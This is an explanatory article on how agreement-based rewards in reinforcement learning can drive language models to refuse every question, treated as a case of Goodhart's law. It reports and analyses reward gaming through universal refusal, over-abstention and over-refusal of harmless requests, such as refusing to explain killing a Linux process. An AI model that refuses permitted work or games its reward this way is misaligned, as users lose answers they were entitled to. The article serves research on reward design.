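# Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning from agreement signals: how a model can learn to refuse every question

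## Agreement rewards, refusals and Goodhart's law

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces responses, a person or program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score, or reward, is often an agreement signal, meaning that it depends on whether the response matches another party's answer or gets its approval. For example, a program may compare the response with a stored answer, a person may say whether they approve of it, or a second model may answer the same question so that the developer can compare the two answers. Developers rely on agreement signals because agreement is usually easier to measure than truth or usefulness.

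A model that declines to answer makes no claim for anyone to disagree with. If training penalizes disagreement and doesn't reward answering, it can push the model towards refusal. A refusal here is any response that declines to answer the question, whatever the reason. In the extreme case, called universal refusal, the model refuses every question, including those it could answer well.

Suppose a developer trains a model on ten questions and deducts one point each time its answer differs from a judge's. Matching answers and refusals lose no points. The model agrees with the judge with probability 0.9 on four of the questions and 0.2 on the other six. Assume for now that these probabilities stay fixed, so that training can only change whether the model answers. Answering then loses an average of 0.1 points on each of the four easy questions and 0.8 on each of the six hard ones. Refusing scores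 better than answering even on the easy ones, so the highest-scoring model refuses all ten.

| What the model does | Coverage (share of questions answered) | Expected agreements | Expected disagreements | Score at −1 per disagreement | Score at +1 per agreement, −1 per disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers all ten | 100% | 4.8 | 5.2 | −5.2 | −0.4 |
| Answers only the four easy ones | 40% | 3.6 | 0.4 | −0.4 | +3.2 |
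| Refuses all ten | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is for a different reward, which also gives a point for each agreement. Under that reward, a model does best by answering the four questions and declining the six, which is what most people would want.

### How training turns scores into behaviour

For any prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$. Researchers call the model, seen as this set of probabilities, the policy, and write it $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. The basic update, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives step by step, has this shape:

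$$\Delta\theta \propto A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in which to move $\theta$ to make response $y$ more likely. The advantage $A$ measures how much better $y$ scored than some baseline. The update makes $y$ more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. So a response that scores zero still gains probability if the alternatives score below zero. This happens to refusals when the reward consists only of penalties.

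Algorithms differ mainly in where they get the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and scores each one against the rest:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose a group of eight responses to one of the six hard questions contains six that disagree with the judge and two refusals. The disagreeing answers each score −1 and the refusals 0, so the mean reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each refusal gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each disagreeing answer about −0.58, so the next update makes refusals more likely. A single refusal among seven disagreeing answers would get an even larger advantage, about +2.65. The size of the penalty doesn't affect these advantages, because deducting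 0.01 points instead of 1 shrinks each reward's difference from the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor.

The pressure to refuse is weaker on the four easy questions, but still present. If each answer has a 0.9 probability of matching, a group of eight contains at least one disagreement about 57% of the time, and in such a mixed group a refusal scores as well as a match.

When all eight responses to a question are refusals, they receive the same reward and every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains more generally that the spread of rewards within a group drives the update, so a group with similar rewards contributes almost nothing, however many of its responses were wrong. Once a model refuses every question, the reward does not train it to stop.

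The full GRPO objective adds two brakes. In the version that *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* uses, training maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right]$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of response $i$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the slightly older policy that generated it. Clipping this ratio to within $\varepsilon$ of 1 limits how far a single batch can move the model. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, penalizes the policy for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the current model's responses, multiplied by the weight $\beta$.

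The KL penalty may not stop a model that began by answering nearly everything from learning to refuse every question. Lambert notes that many projects that train models to reason now switch the penalty off, and Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action* that under certain conditions it fails to prevent universal refusal even when it is on.

### Five things to agree with

The judge in the ten-question example could be any of several parties, and disagreement means something different for each.

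| The response must agree with | Disagreement means | How a refusal fares |
|---|---|---|
| A reference answer | The final answer differs from the stored one | The designer has to choose a score for it |
| A rater, or a reward model (a model trained on human or AI judgments to score responses) | The rater marks the response down or prefers another | It contains no error to mark down, though a rater may dislike the lack of help |
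| Other models | Two models answer the same question differently | Two refusals match |
| Opposing groups | People on at least one side of a dispute object to the response | Neither side finds a position to object to |
| The model's own other samples | The response differs from the most common answer in the group | Identical refusals count as the same answer and can be the most common one |

When answers are marked against a reference, refusal becomes attractive only if the reward's designers make it so. Plain right-or-wrong marking gives a refusal the same score as an error. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) argues that such binary rewards therefore fail to supervise abstention, which is refusal for lack of confidence, as in "I don't know". Designers who want fewer confident errors therefore score abstention above a wrong answer. Their motive is sound, but the gap between the two scores is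 what allows GRPO to reinforce refusal in the arithmetic above.

When the agreement signal comes from the model's own samples, refusals can be rewarded without anyone assigning them a score. A common version is the majority-vote reward, which is 1 for the most frequent answer in the group and 0 for any other. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a proposition that training on this reward drives the probability of the model's initial favourite answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right. The proposition doesn't restrict what the favourite may be. If the model's most likely response to a question is a stock refusal, and the vote-counting program treats refusals as answers, then by the same argument, training leads the model to refuse that question.

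### The law and its variants

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about UK monetary policy, remarked that a regularity that economists observe in data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The best-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) credit Keith Hoskin with that reformulation and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with spreading it.

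In reinforcement learning, the measure is the proxy reward, the score that training uses in place of what the designers want. Lambert distinguishes the resulting failure from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. When a model learns to refuse everything, the fault is in the proxy reward, and the model still generalises. It will refuse new questions too, and those refusals will score as highly as the old ones.

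In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true reward. They generated thousands of small artificial decision problems, such as mazes on a grid, gave each one a true reward and a series of more or less distorted proxies, and optimised the proxies with increasing force. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward fell from an earlier peak as the pressure increased. The pattern is therefore common but not inevitable, at least in toy problems with no language model in them.

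Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, sort the ways a proxy can come apart from a goal into four:

- Regressional: choosing whatever scores highest on an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in the proxy.
- Extremal: optimisation pushes the system into unfamiliar territory, where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: the designer's own intervention breaks the link that made the proxy informative.
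- Adversarial: an agent with goals of its own causes the collapse.

Refusal best fits the extremal variant, specifically the subtype that Manheim and Garrabrant call a change in regime. In their simple model, the goal equals the proxy plus one constant below some threshold and the proxy plus a different constant above it, so someone who has only seen the region below the threshold will misjudge the goal above it. Agreement behaves similarly. Among ordinary answers, it is a fair guide to correctness because there are many more ways to be wrong than right, so two parties who reach the same answer separately are usually both correct. A designer who checks the proxy on ordinary answers will therefore find that it works.

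The ten-question example shows where the proxy stops working. When the model goes from answering everything to answering only the four easy questions, expected disagreements fall from 5.2 to 0.4, while expected agreements fall only from 4.8 to 3.6. The share of its answers expected to match the judge rises from 48% to 90%, which is the improvement the designer wanted. Refusing the four easy questions as well removes the last 0.4 expected disagreements, but also all 3.6 remaining expected agreements. The proxy still rises at this stage, but it no longer tracks the quality of the model's answers because the model doesn't give any.

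The failure is arguably adversarial as well. Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial category includes a "non-causal cobra effect", in which the designer gives an agent the metric as its incentive and the agent's own optimisation then produces an extremal failure. Reinforcement learning fits that description fairly closely, although the model need not have wanted to avoid questions beforehand, and the resulting failure is still extremal.

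How bad universal refusal is depends on what the goal counts. Majka and El-Mhamdi define a strong form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the proxy drives the goal to its minimum, and a weak form, in which the goal stays bounded below its maximum. If the goal is the number of correct answers users receive, universal refusal is the strong form, because that number is zero. If wrong answers also do harm, so that the goal resembles the last column of the first table, refusing everything scores 0 and answering everything scores −0.4. Universal refusal is then the weak form, because its score is slightly better than the model's starting score but far below the 3.2 it could have reached.

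### A bad reward or a failed search

That last comparison matters for diagnosis, because two different faults can produce the same silent model.

One fault is a reward that is highest when the model refuses every question. The penalty-only score in the ten-question example has this fault. A more powerful optimiser would only find the bad policy sooner, so fixing the problem requires changing the reward.

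The other is a reward with a sensible best policy that training fails to reach. The score in the last column of the first table is an example. Its best policy earns 3.2 by answering four questions. But suppose training begins with a model that answers everything, and the easiest thing for it to adjust is a general readiness to answer, shared by all ten questions. If the model answers each question with the same probability $p$, its expected score is $-0.4p$. Lowering $p$ raises the score until $p = 0$, so a developer watching the reward curve sees steady improvement while coverage falls to zero. To reach 3.2, the model has to learn to treat the two kinds of question differently before it stops answering altogether.

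*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a simplified policy with a single prompt, a response with a middling reward can gain probability and stall training for an arbitrarily long time. This can happen when the middling response starts out more likely than the best one, because training pushes each response in proportion to both its current probability and its advantage. If an error earns −1, a refusal 0 and a correct answer +1, refusal seems to be such a response on any question the model is more likely to decline than to answer correctly.

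The division is less clear in real runs because a model's accuracy changes during training. In the experiments of *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), the model earned 1 for a correct number, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong or unreadable answer. At one penalty, answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only above 75% accuracy. The model's accuracy on the training problems it answered passed 75% within 40 steps, and it went on answering 94% of the test problems. At a higher penalty, the model needed 90% accuracy, but it peaked at 80% in one run and 77% in the other. Both runs ended with the model abstaining on at least 99% of the test problems, including every problem that the original model had solved in eight attempts out of eight. Answering most of those problems would probably still have earned more than abstaining, so the reward alone can't explain the abstentions.

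*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports the closest case to universal refusal, in models trained on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. When "I don't know" scored −0.5, the small model Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct never gave that answer and got 49.1% of the questions right. When it scored +0.3, the model answered 100% of the questions this way. Qwen-3-4B-Instruct abstained on only 41.0% with the same +0.3 reward, so the reward alone does not determine how often a model abstains.

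Both studies graded answers against a stored key and gave abstention its own score. As of December 2026, no published run appears to show a language model learning to refuse every question because it was rewarded for agreeing with a judge, other models or its own samples. The case that these rewards can cause universal refusal rests on the mathematics and on experiments that show partial shifts.

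Deployed models have shown a milder, related problem called over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests that they could answer. Around the release of Meta's Llama 2 in 2023, people often tested chat models by asking how to kill a Linux process, and some models refused, saying that killing is wrong. Human raters' approval helped train those models, but the developers' guidelines for training data also shaped how cautious they became, so Lambert thinks it is inaccurate to blame the agreement signal.

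## Scoring rules under which refusing everything pays

Suppose a response earns $a$ points if it agrees with the judge and loses $\lambda$ points if it disagrees, while a refusal scores zero. If the model's answer to a question has probability $q$ of agreeing, then answering earns an average of

$$aq - \lambda(1-q) = (a+\lambda)q - \lambda$$

This is better than refusing only when

$$q > \frac{\lambda}{a+\lambda}$$

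A model that maximises its expected score answers the questions above this threshold and refuses those below it. When $a = 1$, the threshold is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which Che and colleagues call Chow's threshold, after C. K. Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should decline to classify. The threshold depends only on the ratio of $\lambda$ to $a$.

In the ten-question example, $q$ is 0.9 on the four easy questions and 0.2 on the six hard ones, an average of 0.48. The total scores under five different rules are:

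| Points for agreement ($a$) | Penalty for disagreement ($\lambda$) | Threshold | Answers all ten | Answers only the four easy ones | Refuses all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +4.8 | +3.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.4 | +3.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.82 | −18.6 | +1.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.90 | −42.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −5.2 | −0.4 | 0 |

Refusing everything is the best policy only if no question's $q$ is above the threshold, but it beats answering everything whenever the average $q$ is below the threshold. With $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 4.5$, for example, a model that refuses all ten questions scores 18.6 points more than one that answers them all, but 1.8 points less than one that answers only the four easy ones.

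With $a = 0$ the threshold is 1, so any answer with any chance of disagreement loses points on average, whatever the size of the penalty. A small reward for agreement may not help. If $\lambda = 1$, answering the easy questions gains points on average only when $a$ exceeds 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11.

The judge's mistakes also encourage refusal, because $q$ is the chance that the judge agrees with an answer, not the chance that the answer is right. If a model is always right but the judge rejects a fraction $e$ of its answers, in a way the model can't predict, then $q = 1 - e$ on every question. With $a = 1$, answering has a higher expected score than refusing only if $e$ is below $1/(1+\lambda)$. This threshold is 50% at $\lambda = 1$, 18% at $\lambda = 4.5$ and 10% at $\lambda = 9$. Above it, the model maximizes its expected score by refusing every question, even though it knows every answer.

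Error rates of this size are realistic. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to train models to abstain, used a benchmark whose language-model judge matched human annotators 82.3% of the time. If all the judge's mistakes were rejections of correct answers, a model that always answered correctly would be just above the threshold at $\lambda = 4.5$ and below it at $\lambda = 9$. The study trained with a penalty of 1, which leaves much more room for judge error.

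### Paying the model to abstain

Some designers give abstention a score of its own. If a refusal earns $r$ instead of 0, answering pays only when

$$q > \frac{\lambda + r}{a+\lambda}$$

Raising $r$ to $a$ moves the threshold to 1, however small the penalty for errors. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward of this kind, called binary RAR. On short factual questions, it gives 1 for a correct answer, 1 for an explicit statement of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer, so a model that always said it was unsure would get the maximum score. Subtracting 1 from every score gives the penalty-only reward from the ten-question example without changing which policy is best.

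The trained model, a version of Qwen3-8B, didn't refuse every question. When the instructions allowed it to abstain, it did so on 55.2% of the factual questions in PopQA and 27.5% of the difficult science questions in GPQA. Of the PopQA questions it attempted, it got 40.2% right, up from 22.3% before training. On GPQA the figure was 60.9%, up from 49.4%. The share of all questions it got right fell by less than 15% in relative terms, and it mostly abstained where it would otherwise have been wrong.

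One likely reason the model kept answering is that correct answers and abstentions both score 1. Training favors one response over another only when the comparison includes a wrong answer, so it doesn't push the model to abstain on questions it always gets right. Refusing every question still scores highest, but a model can get close to the maximum score without doing so.

Pan and colleagues found less selective refusal with a different method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which they used as a baseline. DPO trains a model on pairs of responses, one marked as better than the other. On questions beyond the model's knowledge, the pairs ranked "I don't know" above a wrong answer. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 69.6% accuracy on one dataset of known and unknown facts, while the other methods all scored above 87%. They attribute the lower score to over-abstention, because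 the model declined most of the unanswerable questions but also many it should have answered.

A designer can also set the threshold at any level by adjusting the abstention reward. Pan and colleagues describe a method by Wu and colleagues (2026) in which the user specifies a risk level $t$ between 0 and 1. Correct answers earn 1, wrong answers lose 1, and abstentions earn $2t - 1$. The formula then gives a threshold of $t$. At $t = 1$, abstention earns as much as a correct answer, so the problem with binary RAR returns.

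### Agreement measured only over answered questions

A developer could avoid choosing a penalty by leaving refusals out of the calculation and measuring what share of the model's answers agree with the judge. This measure also rewards refusal, because the average goes up whenever the model declines a question whose $q$ is below the average for the questions it answers. That is why declining the six hard questions raised expected agreement to 90% in the ten-question example. Declining three of the four easy ones as well leaves it at 90%, so a model that answers one question scores the same as a model that answers four.

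Real questions differ in difficulty by small steps, so the average can keep rising as the model refuses more of them, until it answers only the question it is surest of. If it refuses that one too, the average is zero divided by zero, and the score depends on the evaluation program. If the program reports errors as a share of all questions, or counts "no answers" as "no errors", refusing every question gets a perfect score.

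Accuracy on the answered questions, or selective accuracy, therefore means little without coverage. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, measured how one trades off against the other. They attached a small neural network to a language model, trained it to estimate from the model's internal state whether the final answer would be right, and stopped the response as soon as the estimate fell below a chosen level. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, they compared answering every problem with abstaining on 90% of them. Their percentages translate into these counts for every 1,000 problems:

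| Model | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 100% | 16% | 160 | 840 |
| Phi-3 | 10% | 64% | 64 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5 | 100% | 43% | 430 | 570 |
| Qwen2.5 | 10% | 91% | 91 | 9 |

The method is good at choosing which problems to answer. The best alternative that Davidov and colleagues tested reached only 34% for Phi-3 and 75% for Qwen2.5 at the same coverage. But Qwen2.5 also gives 339 fewer right answers than before, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining on 90% of problems scores higher than answering everything only when each wrong answer loses more than about 0.6 points.

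Davidov and colleagues include this price in their objective. Ignoring the KL penalty, it is

$$J = \alpha r + (1-\alpha)S$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of problems on which the model abstains, $S$ is its selective accuracy and $r$ is the value of an abstention, for instance because a human expert takes over. The best policy abstains when the chance of success is below $r$. If a developer maximises $S$ alone, abstaining costs nothing.

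### Tests on which a refuser did well

Researchers ran into this problem in evaluation before they trained models to abstain. In 2020, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues introduced Google's chatbot Meena in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*. They asked crowd workers whether chatbots' replies made sense in context. To check this measure, they built GenericBot, which replied "I don't know" to every question and "ok" to every statement. The workers judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a real conversational model.

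Adiwardana and colleagues therefore also asked whether each sensible reply was specific to the conversation. None of GenericBot's replies were, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's. Averaging the percentages of sensible and specific replies put DialoGPT ahead, 51% to 35%. A sensible but generic reply still earns half credit under this average, so a bot that always said something safe and generic could in principle score 50%.

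*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. An answer counts as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false. Lin, Hilton and Evans noted that a model answering "No comment" to every question would therefore be perfectly truthful, so they also scored whether each answer was informative. "I have no comment" gets 1.0 for truth but only 0.1 for informativeness when the question has an answer. An answer must score at least 0.5 on both scales to pass the combined test, so this reply fails.

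| Who answered | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, standard prompt | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3, prompt in the style of a blog post | 35.7% | 24.0% |
| GPT-3, "helpful" prompt | 58.1% | 21.4% |
| UnifiedQA, 60 million parameters | 58.0% | 8.0% |
| Human participant | 94% | 87% |

The "helpful" prompt instructed GPT-3 to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. This nearly tripled the share of true answers, but raised the share that were both true and informative by only about three percentage points. The blog-post prompt produced a higher share of answers that were both true and informative, although it also produced many more false ones. UnifiedQA, a far smaller model, had almost the same share of true answers as GPT-3, but its answers were much less informative.

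Test designers can lose the second score when they reuse a benchmark. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a test of 100 questions derived from TruthfulQA, in which models get no supporting evidence and should always abstain. A program that printed "ABSTAIN" every time would score 100%, and the test can't detect whether a model also abstains on questions it should answer. The paper's separate 50-question test includes answerable questions, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on 10% of them.

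A model that refuses everything can also pass tests of whether models refuse dangerous requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones.

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the same benchmarking company, uses a single score in which right and wrong answers offset each other. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked models 6,000 difficult questions on subjects including law, health and software engineering. The instructions told the models to answer only if they were confident. The score is

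$$100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$$

where $c$, $p$ and $i$ are the numbers of correct, partially correct and incorrect answers, and $a$ here is the number of abstentions. A wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, so the threshold for answering is 50%.

A model that refused all 6,000 questions would score 0. As Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, this would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they first tested, because only three scored above zero. The top model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39% of the questions correctly, compared with 36% for Claude 4.1 Opus, but it scored about −10 because it gave a wrong answer in 81% of the cases where it didn't give a correct one. Every model attempted at least 42% of the questions, and all but one attempted at least 65%.

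The scoring rule was sensible, but refusing everything did well here because most of the models guessed too much. If GPT-5 had answered only the questions it got right, it would have scored 39. A refuser's high rank on such a test therefore reflects both how the other models behave and how the test scores refusals.

Newer models score far higher than a model that refuses every question. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* shows Claude Fable 5.2 in first place at its maximum setting, with a score of 67 and 79% of questions correct. These two figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly.

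The same leaderboard separately ranks models by hallucination rate, the share of non-correct responses that are wrong answers rather than partial answers or abstentions. A model that refuses every question gets 0%, the best possible result. Claude Fable 5.2's rate works out to more than half, while two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis ranked another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, first at 1%. A low rate shows that a model seldom gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, but it doesn't measure how much the model knows.

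### Why refusals still need some credit

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests give refusals no advantage over wrong answers, and that this teaches models to bluff. If a right answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, then $\lambda = 0$ and the threshold is 0. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday at random will be right about once in 365 tries, so on average it scores higher than a model that admits ignorance and always gets 0. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that under such grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

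Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its marking guide an honest "I don't know" might score below a fair response containing made-up facts. Developers compete on these benchmarks, where a model that admits uncertainty will score lower than an otherwise identical one that always guesses. The researchers therefore doubt that adding a few specialised hallucination tests would help much, and want the main benchmarks to change their scoring.

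The paper proposes stating a threshold in each question's instructions: the model should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Substituting that penalty into Chow's formula gives back $t$. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% needs 9. For 75% the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile from 67% confidence.

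Stating the threshold in the instructions also lets a single model do well at every setting by adjusting how readily it answers, and evaluators can check whether it makes that adjustment. When the penalty is unstated, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher depends on the test.

Kalai and colleagues are right that a refusal should score higher than an error. Their rule also rewards correct answers, unlike the penalty-only reward. They point out that a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but under their rule such a model is optimal only if its confidence in any answer never exceeds $t$. The experiments in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* give some support to rewarding abstention moderately, which reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in the larger models.

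A scoring rule can be risky to train on even if its best policy is good. At a 90% target, the ten-question model would score −42 by answering everything and much higher by refusing everything.

### Scoring a refuser before training

Developers can check for this before training by replacing every response with "I don't know", running the reward program on the training questions and noting the average score. Repeating the test with several wordings, and with a vague non-answer like GenericBot's "ok", shows whether the grader treats them differently. If the reward compares two models' answers, both models should refuse in the test, because the score for a refusal depends on the other model's answer.

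The refuser's score needs two comparisons. One is with the starting model's current score. The other is with the best score the starting model could get by choosing which questions to answer. To estimate that, a developer can sample several answers to each of the $N$ training questions, use the share that agree with the judge as an estimate of that question's $q_i$, and calculate

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\big(0,\ (a+\lambda)q_i - \lambda\big)$$

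This estimate applies when a refusal scores zero. It tends to be too high because a few chance agreements can push a question over the threshold. For example, at $\lambda = 4.5$ and with eight samples per question, a question on which the model agrees with the judge half the time will appear worth answering about 3.5% of the time. Choosing the questions with one set of samples and scoring them with another removes this bias.

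If the refuser scores at least as high as the selective model, the reward favours universal refusal unless training makes the model considerably more accurate, so the designer should change the reward first. If the refuser scores between the starting model and the selective one, the selective model still scores highest, but training may get stuck on "I don't know" before finding that policy. Che and colleagues prove that the form of collapse they study can occur only when answering everything loses points on average, a condition this test would detect.

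The safest penalty is one that makes refusing everything score lower than both answering everything and answering only the easy questions. In the ten-question example, with $a = 1$, refusing everything scores below answering everything if $\lambda$ is less than 0.92, and declining the hard questions raises the score if $\lambda$ is more than 0.25. A penalty of 0.5 meets both conditions. Answering everything then scores 2.2, answering only the easy questions scores 3.4 and refusing everything scores 0. A developer who wants a more cautious model could start with this penalty and raise it once the model has learned to decline the hard questions. The model would then agree with the judge on 90% of the questions it answers, and refusing everything would score higher only if the penalty exceeded 9.

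## Training that gets stuck on "I don't know"

The agreement signal in this section is whether the model's answer matches an answer key. The model gets 1 point for a match, loses 1 for a mismatch, and gets 0 for abstaining. Researchers call this a ternary reward. Answering has a positive expected reward when the model is more than 50% likely to be right, which is Chow's threshold for a penalty of 1. The best policy therefore answers those questions and abstains on the rest. But some training runs with this reward, or a similar one, have ended with the model abstaining on almost everything.

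### One group of eight

Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to a hard question, and seven are wrong while one is "I don't know". As in the first section's GRPO example, the abstention gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each wrong answer gets about −0.38.

The same numbers come out whatever the designer pays for abstaining, provided it is more than an error earns. If the gap between the two rewards is $d$, the abstention lies $7d/8$ above the mean, each error lies $d/8$ below it, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{7}\,d/8$. The gap then cancels:

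$$A_{\text{abstention}} = \frac{7d/8}{\sqrt{7}\,d/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65 \qquad A_{\text{error}} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{7}} \approx -0.38$$

As abstentions become more common, each one gets a smaller advantage. In a group with $k$ abstentions and $8-k$ errors, an abstention's advantage is $\sqrt{(8-k)/k}$, which is 1 when $k=4$ and 0.38 when $k=7$. A group of eight abstentions gives no reward signal at all. The model may still know the answer, but GRPO can only reinforce responses that the model produces. If it abstains 99% of the time, about 92% of groups contain only abstentions, and at 99.9%, about 99% do. A correct answer among seven abstentions would get an advantage of +2.65, so the model could recover in principle, but such groups are rare by then.

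Questions that the model knows well train it to answer instead. If seven responses are correct and one is an abstention, the abstention gets an advantage of −2.65. The outcome depends on the mix of questions and on how often the model already abstains. Suppose that every question trains the same general readiness to answer, and that each group contains exactly one abstention. Averaged over the possible groups, the abstention's advantage is about +1.01 on a hard question, where the model's answers are right 20% of the time, and −1.66 on an easy one, where they are right 90% of the time. Training then favours abstention if hard questions outnumber easy ones by more than about 1.6 to 1. The ten-question example has six hard and four easy, or 1.5 to 1, so training would push the model slightly towards answering. But in groups with seven abstentions and one answer, the threshold is only 1.33 to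 1, and the same ten questions push the model towards more abstention. Without the division by the standard deviation, they would favour abstention in both cases.

### A success with the ternary reward

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used the ternary reward to make models hallucinate less. They trained models with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions for which they also supplied retrieved web pages, and a language model judged whether each answer matched the reference. For comparison, they trained the same models with a binary reward, which gave −1 to errors and abstentions alike. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, with the web pages, were:

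| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| Ternary reward | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |

The ternary reward more than halved the share of wrong answers, and the model got more questions right than before training. It abstained 84.5% of the time on a subset of questions that almost no method answered correctly, but only 2.7% of the time on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems that it hadn't trained on. It got 84.6% of the GSM8K problems right, slightly more than the original model did.

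Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. The model abstained on 15.4% of questions at −0.5 and 33.7% at +0.5, so its behaviour changed gradually. At +0.5, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model is more than 75% sure, yet it still answered about two thirds of the questions.

To explain why the reward works, the paper sorts the groups that GRPO sampled during training. Abstentions became more common in groups that contained only errors and abstentions, and less common in groups that contained an abstention and at least one correct answer. The paper calls the second kind "anti-abstention" groups, but the abstention's advantage in them is negative only if correct answers outnumber wrong ones. With one correct answer, six errors and one abstention, the abstention still has an advantage of +0.90.

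One of their runs did collapse. They kept the ternary reward and changed only the judge, replacing it with a simple rule-based program. The trained model then answered 3.6% of the questions wrongly and almost none correctly, so it abstained on about 96%. They attribute this to the program's cruder feedback, since a language model can recognise a correct answer that is worded differently. This fits the earlier calculation that abstaining can become the best policy when a judge rejects enough correct answers.

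The question mix may explain why the main runs stayed selective. Che and colleagues suggest that answering every question in TruthRL's training data may not have lost points on average, and the collapse they describe can occur only when it does. The figures for Llama fit this, because the untrained model already gave more right answers than wrong ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, working without the web pages, is harder to explain this way. It began with 30.6% of CRAG questions right and 48.1% wrong, yet after training it still answered about a third of them, with 24.9% right, 8.7% wrong and 66.4% abstentions.

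### The abstention trap

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) report much worse behaviour under the same reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on NaturalQuestions, a set of short factual questions, this time without any documents. Abstention rose rapidly in the first training steps while accuracy fell, with models "often abstaining on all queries". Accuracy fell early at all three batch sizes they tried. The fall was worst at the smallest, 64, where the model soon abstained on every question and stopped learning.

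They call this the abstention trap, and traced it to groups like the one with seven errors. They sampled eight responses per question from both models on two datasets, then set aside the groups that can't affect abstention, such as those whose eight responses were all of one type. The most common kind of remaining group contained only errors and abstentions. Any reward that ranks abstaining above an error reinforces abstention in all of these groups, so early training can teach the model to abstain before it has learned to answer more questions correctly.

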